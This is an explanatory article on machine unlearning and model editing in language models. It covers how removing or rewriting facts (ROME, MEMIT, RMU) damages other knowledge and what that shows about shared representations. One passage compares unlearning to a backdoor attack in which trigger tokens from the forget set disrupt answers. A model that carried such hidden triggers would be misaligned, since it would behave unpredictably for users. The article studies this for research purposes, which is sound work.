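# Knowledge Entanglement Revealed by Collateral Damage in Machine Unlearning and Model Editing

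## Unlearning, model editing and what collateral damage can show

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer uses, some chosen knowledge or behaviour. Model editing is narrower. It changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer for one chosen fact. Both are meant to leave everything else unchanged, but in language models they tend to affect other things too. A model that has lost the target knowledge may also do worse on neighbouring subjects, or on subjects with no visible link to the target. Any such unwanted loss or change is called collateral damage.

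Engineers want to reduce collateral damage. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, are also interested in it because it might be evidence of how a model stores knowledge. If removing one body of knowledge repeatedly damages another, it is plausible that the model stored the two together, but several more mundane explanations fit the same observation.

### Inside a transformer layer

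Nearly all current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

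Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, often called the MLP. Attention moves information between tokens. For example, in "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", it lets the last token's hidden state carry something about the Eiffel Tower. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, damps most of the negative ones, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. The small research models trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) have 16 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers, 32 attention heads per layer and 4,096 units in each feed-forward part.

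In a standard transformer, every token goes through the same weights, whatever the text is about, so a weight change meant for one answer alters, in principle, the computation for every other input. If training changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the output for hidden state h changes by ΔW·h. A single ordinary training step on one token with hidden state h_A produces a ΔW whose effect on another hidden state h_B is proportional to the dot product h_A·h_B. The effect is therefore zero if the two hidden states are perpendicular and nearly the full change if they are closely aligned. This is only a first approximation, because real unlearning takes many steps through many layers, but it is the basic reason why damage spreads and why it spreads unevenly.

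### What unlearning and editing are for

One purpose of unlearning is privacy. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants language models to stop answering questions about them. Retraining without the article would work but cost far too much, so the developer modifies the trained model instead. Another purpose is safety. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model without hazardous knowledge in theory cannot supply it, even to someone who gets past the model's refusals.

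Editing is more often used to correct or study a model. Suppose a model names a prime minister who has since left office, and an editor changes some weights so that the model names the successor. Some other answers should also change, such as the name of the prime minister's spouse, but others, such as the country's capital, should stay the same.

Unlearning usually starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the knowledge to remove, and the retain set holds examples of what should stay. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the common training objective as a weighted sum:

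total loss = α_f × (loss on the forget set) + α_r × (loss on the retain set)

Minimising the forget term pushes the model towards wrong, scrambled or empty answers on the forget set. The retain term pulls it back towards its old behaviour on the retain set, and the two weights set the balance between these terms. The loss has no separate term for text outside both sets.

For the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. The task is to remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of these authors and keep the rest. The benchmark also includes questions about real authors and general world facts, which are less closely related to the removed material, to measure how far the damage spreads. Because the 200 authors are fictitious, researchers know exactly which text a model learned about them from,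 which nobody knows for virology.

Adjacent knowledge is harmless knowledge close in subject to the target, such as introductory virology when the target is hazardous biology. Researchers identify it in different ways. Wybitul and colleagues use topics, counting medicine, chemistry and earth science as adjacent when the forget set is Wikipedia's biology articles. Ko and colleagues use keywords. They have a language model write harmless questions around words from the forget set, so a cooking question about mixing ingredients can count as adjacent to a text about dangerous mixtures.

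It is also unclear how much loss should count as damage. TOFU's ideal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. A model that had never seen any biology articles would presumably know a bit less chemistry too, since biology articles contain some. Part of the drop in chemistry could therefore occur even under a perfect method. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) allows for this by sorting earlier findings into losses of knowledge inferentially linked to the target, losses of knowledge common to both sets, and over-forgetting caused by the procedure itself.

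### The older form of the observation

Cognitive scientists encountered a version of this problem in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. French (1999) recounts the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network learned 17 sums involving one, such as 3+1, until it got them all right. Then it learned 17 sums involving two. Within five learning trials on the new sums, its score on the old ones fell to 20%. After ten trials it was 1%, and by 15 the network got none of the old sums right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. They suspected that it was caused by the network's single set of shared weights, which also allows such networks to generalise.

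In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) had already made the suspicion more exact by arguing that forgetting follows directly from overlap between the activation patterns of different items. He measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging over the units, so the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) overlap by 0.3. He then altered the training rule so that a few units carried most of each pattern. After learning something new, a standard network with eight hidden units needed 330 cycles on average to relearn an old association. Concentrating activity in one unit cut this to 81 cycles, and two units cut it to 53, but four or more gave no benefit. French expected networks with more concentrated activity to generalise less well, and gave as the limiting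 case a look-up table, which never forgets but cannot generalise.

These networks had no retain set. French noted that new learning destroys old learning unless training keeps returning to the old material. The network in the addition experiment forgot the earlier sums both because they shared weights with the later ones and because training did not return to them. A network that small was certain to share weights between the two sets of sums, so the forgetting could not show that they had anything more specific in common than the network itself.

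### Three senses of entanglement

Researchers use "entanglement" for overlap in behaviour, in activations and in weights, often without saying which.

Two bodies of knowledge are entangled in the behavioural sense if they are damaged together. Maini and colleagues come close to this sense when they describe learning and unlearning as entangled because their baseline methods could not forget one set of authors without lowering test scores on the rest. Overlap in activations means that texts on the two subjects produce similar hidden states. Wybitul and colleagues measure it by averaging the final-layer hidden states of each text sample and checking how well the samples from two subjects separate. Overlap in weights means that the same weights are necessary for both subjects.

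Two subjects can have well-separated hidden states at the last layer and still depend on the same weights in an early one. They can also fail together with little specific overlap in hidden states or weights, if the method damages everything. The term "entanglement" is clearer when it refers only to internal overlap, because joint damage cannot be evidence of entanglement if it is entanglement by definition. Wybitul and colleagues use the term this way, defining entanglement as shared representations, processing pathways or parameters. They distinguish it from localization, which concerns where in the network a piece of knowledge resides. Knowledge confined to a small, well-defined part of the network can still share that part with other knowledge.

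### The inference and its rivals

If removing A reliably harms B, one might infer that A and B share a mechanism, meaning that one internal component serves both, so changing it changes both. There are four other possible explanations for the harm.

- The method was crude and damaged more of the network than the removal of A required.
- The retain set contained nothing like B, so training did nothing to keep B intact.
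- Unlearning taught the model to suppress its answers when certain words appear, and questions about B happen to contain those words.
- The researchers selected the test questions about B because the model fails them.

Neuropsychologists have the same difficulty with brain injury. Gerlach, Barton and colleagues explain that their field gives less weight to deficits that occur together than to deficits that occur separately, because a disorder that commonly affects the structures behind two independent processes can damage both.

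Crude unlearning methods are probably responsible for some collateral damage. Wybitul and colleagues compared several methods on the same models. Weight divergence regularization pushes the weights as far as it can from their original values while training on the retain set. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a random direction and holds those of retain-set text in place. At the same measured level of forgetting, the loss on retained text was about 100 times smaller under RMU. The models had stored their knowledge in the same way in both cases, so the size of the damage alone is a poor measure of how much knowledge is shared. Where the damage occurs may be a better measure. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a gentler method preserves more of the related material, but they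 also trace the damage partly to correlated features from pretraining. This suggests that a crude update causes the damage and shared structure influences where it occurs.

Lack of protection is harder to separate from sharing because the two usually occur together. In the experiments by Wybitul and colleagues, spillover is greater for the adjacent articles than for the retained ones. The adjacent articles are both closer to biology and absent from the unlearning objective, so we can't determine from this comparison which difference is responsible.

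The suppression account comes from Dang and colleagues, who compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. They argue that methods such as RMU teach the model to link tokens from the forget set with a scrambled hidden state, so a single such token in a harmless question can disrupt the answer. Their theorem treats the token as adding small Gaussian noise of variance η to the hidden state. The output then shifts by a Gaussian amount with covariance η·JᵀJ, where J is the sensitivity of the output to the hidden state. The noise model is a fairly strong assumption, but the formula has no term for whether the model stored B near A, so damage can arise without such overlap. A and B arguably share the suppression as a component afterwards, but it reveals little about the original model because unlearning created it.

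Ko and colleagues provide the clearest example of selecting test questions for failure. They trained a second model to write questions, gave it the highest reward for valid questions that drew gibberish from the unlearned model, and kept only the questions that earned that reward. Of these, 98.7% received the lowest quality score, which shows that such gaps exist but not how often a user would encounter one. They also wrote keyword questions without reference to any unlearned model, and 75.2% of those received the lowest score. Selection for failure does not explain that result, but suppression might, because the keyword questions focus on words from the forget set.

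Even if a researcher rules out all four, the shared mechanism could still be too general to be interesting. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time. Of the 3,510 transistors, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games they tried. The games do share those transistors, but the transistors carry out elementary operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. Similarly, a model could get worse at two school subjects together because both need grammar. The inference becomes informative when the damage is selective, so that B suffers while some C, with equal protection and equally hard questions, does not.

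### How co-occurrence can produce a shared mechanism

A model may store A and B together because they appear together in the training text, so their co-occurrence need not count as a fifth rival explanation for why they are damaged together.

The argument depends on superposition, the storing of more items than a layer has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text. The network gave each word i a direction w_i in a much smaller space and rebuilt the word's presence f_i as

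f̂_i = ReLU( |w_i|²·f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)·f_j + b_i )

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and b_i is a learned offset. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference from the other words present. If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and the network would do best to keep directions nearly perpendicular and let a negative offset cut off the remainder. Real words do not occur independently. "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so a positive dot product between their directions helps to rebuild "Christmas", and the trained network lined them up accordingly. Words of similar kinds formed distinct clusters when the compressed space had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 and came back with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

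To connect this to unlearning, suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have length one and a dot product of 0.6, and someone deletes the "December" direction from the space. "Christmas" keeps 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of its own signal, and it also loses the support it got from "December". If the directions had been perpendicular, it would have lost nothing. Here the damage does reflect a shared mechanism, which exists because the words appeared together in the text.

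Prieto and colleagues did not run that deletion, and an autoencoder trained on word lists is very different from a language model. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that correlated data can produce such clusters but cautions that their shape also depends on the training objective. Features that occur together also do not always overlap. In a smaller test with 12 artificial features, Prieto and colleagues found that the overlap disappeared as the compressed space approached 12 dimensions. Each feature then had its own direction, although the features were as correlated as before.

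## Why overwriting one stored fact shifts others

Unlearning changes a model through many small training steps, so its side effects are hard to trace to a cause. Standard model editing methods instead change the weights by an explicit formula, from which one can derive how an edit affects every other fact in the same layer.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later editing methods build on. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle, and edits the fact by replacing the object.

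### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues used a technique called causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every hidden state. Then they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens and ran the model again, which made "Seattle" less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved hidden state at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carries information the answer depends on.

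The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only an attention output recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up the subject's properties once the model has processed the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing works. These differences matter less for side effects, because the formula is the same whichever layer an editor changes.

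ROME treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a look-up table. The matrix's input is the key, k, and its output, Wk, is the value, v. To edit a fact, ROME changes W so that the subject's key produces a new value.

The key comes from the subject alone. The editor runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random prefixes, records the key at the name's last token, and takes the average as k*. Next the editor searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new object when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. The last step is to compute a new matrix Ŵ that maps k* exactly to v* and otherwise changes the outputs for existing keys as little as possible, in total squared error. The solution is

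Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, the average of kkᵀ over many of them. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is what "rank-one" means.

ROME edits one fact in one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts at once and called the result MEMIT. It spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the editor first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would convey the new object. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The editor runs the model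 again after each step, because a change in one layer alters the keys in all later ones. Within a layer the update is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts and R holds the differences between the wanted and the present values. C₀ is the covariance of the old keys times a constant, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective. ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error in it and minimises the total error over old and new facts together.

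### The effect on other facts

Suppose another fact has the key k. Multiplying the change in W by k shows how far its value moves under ROME:

shift = (v* − Wk*) × (kᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the full intended edit. The second is a single number, the fraction of that edit the other fact receives, and it equals 1 when k = k*. Every other fact therefore moves along the same line as the target, and facts differ only in how far and which way they move.

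In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and both keys have length one, so the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the keys. If the cosine is 0.2, an edit that moves the Space Needle's value 10 units towards Paris also moves the other fact's value 2 units towards Paris. If the cosine is 0, the other value does not move.

C steers the update away from directions that many keys use. The keys (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) overlap only in the first coordinate and have a cosine of 0.36. If C is the identity, the fraction is 36%. If the mean square of the first coordinate across all keys is nine times that of each of the other two, the fraction drops to 0.04/0.68, or about 6%. So in ROME, overlap between two facts matters much more when it is peculiar to them than when they share it with most other text.

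For a single edit, MEMIT gives the same expression with C₀ in place of C and 1 added to the denominator. This makes the shift smaller, but it shrinks the target's own change by the same factor, so the other fact still shifts by the same fraction of the target's change.

For most pairs of facts, the fraction seems to be small. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. For each edit, they tested neighbouring subjects for which the old object is still the right answer, such as other buildings in Seattle when the edit changes one building's location. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a higher probability than the newly inserted one in 78.1% of these cases before editing and 75.4% after. In GPT-J, the figure fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the new fact reduced it to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and 10.3% in GPT-J. The method must be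 responsible for most of the damage from fine-tuning, as in the comparison of unlearning methods by Wybitul and colleagues.

Facts about the same subject share a key. A transformer reads from left to right, so its state at the end of "The Space Needle" can't depend on whether the location or the height comes up next. The fraction is therefore 1, and when the location is edited, only the search for v* can keep the height unchanged. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark of 4,503 subjects that have at least three facts each. When MEMIT was used to edit two facts about one subject in GPT-J, the two keys had a cosine near 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the two subjects differed. ROME and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, showed the same interference. Fine-tuning and two other methods showed little of it, though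 they were worse at editing in general.

### What the linear account leaves out

The formula is exact for one matrix, but the model's answer also depends on all the later layers, which may amplify the shifted value or make no use of it. A shift from Seattle towards Paris matters for a question about which city a building is in, but perhaps not for one about its architect. Editing several layers also changes the keys in the later ones, so overlaps measured before the edit are no longer quite accurate.

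There is also a threshold. A model gives whichever answer scores highest, so a shift has no visible effect until a competitor overtakes the correct answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, call the gap between the correct answer and its nearest competitor the margin. If a fact has a margin of 2.5 and each edit takes away 1, a test of accuracy shows no damage after two edits, and the third changes the answer. For ordinary training on new facts, they derive the approximation

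probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η√(S/d)) )

in which g is a decreasing function, m is the margin, η the learning rate and d the number of dimensions. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and the keys of all the new facts. A confident answer can survive a good deal of overlap, and an answer that passes the test may already have moved.

The damage can also look larger than a set of proportional shifts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, where each relation leads to a neighbour one to four places away. The model's representations of the entities also formed rings. When the researchers used ROME to give one entity a new neighbour, the ring became distorted and sometimes disappeared. The distortion grew with the distance between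 the old and new neighbours. They found similar distortions in the ring that represents the days of the week in pretrained language models.

Part of this fits the linear formula. A more distant neighbour probably needs a larger v* − Wk*, and moving each entity a different amount along the same line would bend a ring. But the model relied on the ring's shape to infer facts it had never seen in training, and the formula does not account for the loss of those inferences.

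### Measuring the overlap between facts

Facts go out of date all the time, so a practical editor would have to change the same model again and again, which researchers call lifelong editing. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula to this case. If the i-th edit has the key kᵢ and the new value vᵢ, then after n edits the value of another fact with key k has moved by

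Σᵢ p(kᵢ, k) × (vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ), where p(kᵢ, k) = (kᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

The same sum applies to a fact that an editor inserted earlier, but it includes only the edits made after that fact, so the oldest edits are the most exposed to interference. The second factor can't be zero, because every edit changes something, so the only way to guarantee no interference is for every p to be zero.

p is a dot product of whitened keys. Whitening multiplies each key by C^(−1/2) so that the keys as a whole are equally strong in every direction. Hu and colleagues call it superposition whenever two whitened keys are not perpendicular. The term usually means storing more items than a layer has dimensions. Their definition is broader, since it also covers keys that overlap simply because their subjects are alike.

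Hu and colleagues measured p, the overlap between two facts' keys, in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They took 128 CounterFact facts that all the models complete correctly, recorded the key at each subject's last token in every layer, and computed p for all pairs. Every layer of every model had pairs with non-zero overlap. The distribution had a mean of about zero and heavy tails, so most pairs were nearly perpendicular and a few overlapped strongly. Its kurtosis, a statistic that is high when rare extreme values account for much of the spread, tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. They interpret this as a scaling law by which larger models store facts with less superposition.

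Kurtosis is an odd measure of this interference because it stays the same if every overlap doubles, even though the interference would double too. Larger models also have longer keys, and random vectors are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. The typical cosine between two of them is about 0.02 in 3,000 dimensions and 0.008 in 16,000, so overlaps would shrink somewhat with model size even if training did nothing to separate facts.

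Shared final tokens can also explain the strongest overlaps. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had a p of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. The seven include the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues regard such pairs as closely related knowledge that the model processes similarly, but in all seven the two names also end the same way. GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, as Meng and colleagues note in their work on MEMIT, so its first feed-forward part receives only the vector for the current token. Two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys in that layer, regardless of what else the model stores about them.

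An edit in that layer would probably carry over from one Vladimir to the other through a shared component, but that component relates to spelling. Editing methods don't normally change that layer anyway. ROME's default layer in GPT-J is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and MEMIT starts at layer 3.

### Whether superposition explains failed lifelong editing

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason lifelong editing fails. Their derivation supports only the weaker claim that an edit would leave other facts in its layer undisturbed if all whitened keys were perpendicular. It doesn't establish that the existing overlaps are large enough to ruin a model.

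If overlaps average about zero, positive and negative shifts should partly cancel, so total interference should grow more like the square root of the number of edits than linearly, as they expect it to. Suppose an editor makes 1,000 edits of equal size, all in one direction, and their overlaps with some other fact are randomly 0.02 or −0.02. The typical total shift in that fact is 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.6 times the size of one edit. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the total would be 20 times the size of one edit. Real edits are neither equal in size nor independent, so it is hard to say which figure is more accurate, even with the distribution of p.

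The paper's one editing experiment applies ROME to GPT-J repeatedly and shows the model's confidence in unrelated facts declining until it forgets them. The experiment does not compare high-overlap and low-overlap facts, so any cause that builds up with editing would fit the result.

One cause of model collapse after editing was an error in ROME's code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original program used two different versions of the key in the update formula. The denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is always positive when the key is the same throughout, but mixing two versions can bring it close to zero, which would make the update enormous. GPT-J collapsed at some random point in every sequence of edits under the original code, and kept far more of its performance with one consistent key. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also links the collapse to a mismatch between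 keys with and without a prefix. After this was corrected, the edits that had caused collapse left between 89% and 100% of the tested unrelated answers intact in three models.

The error explains sudden collapse better than slow decline. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that performance on neighbouring facts declines steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, and interference is still a good candidate explanation for that decline.

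Overlap in the original model isn't enough to cause failure. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J and tested it on unrelated facts chosen at random. Its accuracy was 27.0% before editing and 26.6% after MEMIT inserted all the facts together, but 0.9% after ROME inserted them one at a time. Both methods started from the same model with the same overlaps, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how an editing method handles them. The comparison has weaknesses, since random facts are seldom close to the edited ones and the error in ROME's code may have contributed to its low figure.

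Cai and Cao (2024) tested the interference account indirectly in *O-Edit* by making successive updates perpendicular to one another, and report that models can then take thousands of edits. The result supports interference as a cause of the decline, but it doesn't confirm the superposition claim that crowded keys produce that interference. The constraint applies to the directions in which values move, whereas null-space editing works on the keys. An older fact with an overlapping key therefore still receives a fraction of each new edit, though in a direction that presumably matters less to it.

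A better test would vary the overlap and keep everything else the same. Kaplan and colleagues did this for fine-tuning. They taught a version of the Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that various invented places lie in various real countries, and then checked how much it had forgotten of what it knew before. Some of the invented names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two intermediate sets had identifier tokens in place of one or two tokens of a recombined name. These are the results with 10,000 new facts of each kind:

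| Kind of name | Mean cosine with real cities before training | Drop in accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the drop reached 39 points for recombined names and stayed between 0 and 4 for random identifiers.

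The damage therefore follows overlap, which in this experiment existed before training. But the result counts against the idea that facts interfere because the model is running out of capacity, since a million random identifiers need capacity too. Similarity is a more likely source of the overlap here than crowding. The test covers only one relation and four levels of overlap, and the cosines come from hidden states at the last layer, although the order was the same in all but the earliest layers. The model is also more likely to treat a name as a city if it looks more like Bergamo, so the shared component may be no more specific than the general notion of a city.

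The evidence for editing itself is correlational. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, 2026) found, using five editing methods and three models, that other facts shifted more when their hidden states were more similar to the edited fact's before the edit.

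## Ripple effects after an edit, wanted and unwanted

Editing one fact in a model can change others, and researchers call these changes ripple effects. A ripple effect is wanted if it follows logically from the edit, and otherwise it counts as damage. An edit can therefore go wrong by leaving a fact unchanged that should have changed with it, as well as by causing unwanted changes.

The two failures point to different faults in how a model stores facts. If an edit leaves an implied fact unchanged, the model probably stored that fact separately from the edited one. If an edit changes an independent fact, the two facts presumably share something inside the model. Models have both problems, so the overlaps in how they store facts do not match the logical connections between those facts.

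### Six tests for one edit

The benchmark RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), sorts the facts around an edit into six groups. Suppose an editor inserts the false fact that Portugal borders Andorra. These are the tests:

- Logical generalisation checks the rules that a relation obeys. Borders run both ways, so Andorra should now border Portugal.
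- Compositionality I joins the edit to a fact about the new object. Andorra's official language is Catalan, so Catalan should now be an official language of one of Portugal's neighbours.
- Compositionality II reaches the edited fact from a different subject. The country whose capital is Lisbon should now border Andorra.
- Subject aliasing uses another name for the subject. The Portuguese Republic should border Andorra too.
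- Preservation applies when a relation can have several objects. Portugal should still border Spain.
- Relation specificity checks other properties of the subject. Portugal's currency should still be the euro.

The benchmark has 4,000 edits. Half are true facts recently added to Wikidata, a public database. The rest are false, with 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 test questions on average, all about facts within two steps of the edit.

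Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, stating which ones depend on which, and used these rules to determine what counts as damage. Such rules are easy to write for borders and currencies, but harder in general. For example, if Portugal bordered Andorra, it would have to be larger or lie further east, so a rule that treats area as independent of borders would penalise a model for a sensible inference.

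### How the editing methods scored

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a separate network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more local change. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. The researchers kept only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had shown the necessary knowledge beforehand, so failed edits and missing knowledge cannot explain the low scores. For GPT-J, this left 717 to 801 edits in each of the three subsets.

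Average accuracy over all six tests ranged from 38% to 66%. For GPT-2 XL, the four weaker tests came out as follows, averaged over the three subsets:

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

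Subject aliasing was much easier, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. Preservation scores were erratic. MEMIT scored 100% on GPT-2 XL for popular subjects and 20% for random ones, but there was only about one preservation question for every two edits.

Much of this pattern follows from how ROME's formula treats overlapping keys. Portugal's borders and its currency share a key, so the formula doesn't protect the currency when the borders are edited. "The Portuguese Republic" has different tokens, but by the middle layers the model has presumably recognised the same country, so its key should be similar. "Andorra" has a different key, so the edit may barely affect it.

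More overlap between the keys for Portugal and Andorra would not have helped with the reversed fact, because a rank-one edit moves every value along the same line. The edit pushes Portugal's value towards "borders Andorra", so with overlapping keys it would push Andorra's value the same way, when the right answer is Portugal. This overlap only helps with facts that should receive the same new answer, such as the same fact stated with an alias for Portugal. Logical generalisation can therefore fail even when two facts share a lot, if what they share does not represent how one follows from the other.

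Compositionality II fits less well, because ROME scores 37.7% where one would expect a score near zero. A question about the country whose capital is Lisbon never mentions Portugal, so the edited key might not appear. The hidden state at the end of such a description may resemble the one for the country's name, or some of the correct answers may not have depended on the edit.

In the logical generalisation test, ROME scored 53.8% on GPT-J for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a popular subject has more consequences, since Wikidata has about 115 facts on each popular subject and 13 on each random one. Training text also presumably states many of those consequences outright. A model trained on many statements that France borders Spain and that Spain borders France may well store both facts, and doesn't have to derive one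 from the other.

### Wrong answers after an edit

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures to produce a wanted ripple for each of three models edited with ROME. The model still gave the old answer in 27% of the failures for GPT-2 XL, 24% for GPT-NeoX and 20.5% for LLaMA, as it would if the edit had simply never reached the implied fact. In the other cases, the model named something else, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, for instance by writing "unknown".

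The edit therefore seems to change the model's answers about many of the facts it implies, but to wrong ones. These percentages probably understate how often the model keeps its old answer when it should change it, though. The sample appears to include all the tests, and on the relation specificity test the old answer is the right one, so a failure there can never fall into the "old answer" category.

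### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In-context editing means stating the new fact at the start of the prompt and asking the model to imagine that it is true. It is a useful control for weight editing because it uses the same model and questions but leaves the weights unchanged.

In-context editing beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA, averaged over the three subsets. On popular subjects, LLaMA's logical generalisation was 22.0% with ROME and 57.2% with in-context editing. GPT-3, which Cohen and colleagues could test only with in-context editing, averaged between 77.7% and 90.3%. It was weakest at logical generalisation, partly because it declined to answer about half of a sample of those questions.

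The models could therefore draw many of these inferences when the new fact was in the prompt, but they did so far less well when an editor had written the fact into the weights. A model could keep two facts consistent by storing them together, but it could also infer the second from the first when asked.

The prompt also caused unwanted changes, although it altered no weights. In the relation specificity test on random subjects, GPT-NeoX answered correctly on 61.9% of the independent facts after the prompt and 50.7% after ROME, having answered correctly on all of them before. The two sets of edits were not identical, because each method's failed edits were excluded. Still, some of the apparent damage in this test must come from how the model processes a strange claim. The LLaMA results are a clearer sign of damage from the weight change itself, with 69.6% after the prompt and 38.9% after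 ROME.

### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the same problem with longer chains. To answer a multi-hop question such as "What is the official language of a country that borders Portugal?", the model must combine several facts. The benchmark has 9,218 chains of two to four facts with false edits, and 1,868 with real changes such as a new head of government. All the chains use facts that GPT-J can recall individually.

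In tests on 3,000 of the false-edit chains, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly before editing. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly. With MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly. Zhong and colleagues counted a chain as correct if the model got any one of three phrasings right, so the model's true reliability is probably lower.

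After ROME, the model could still recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains, including facts that nobody had edited, so forgotten links do not explain the missing answers. GPT-J often failed to combine facts it knew even before it was edited, as the starting figure of 40.5% shows, and editing made this weakness much worse.

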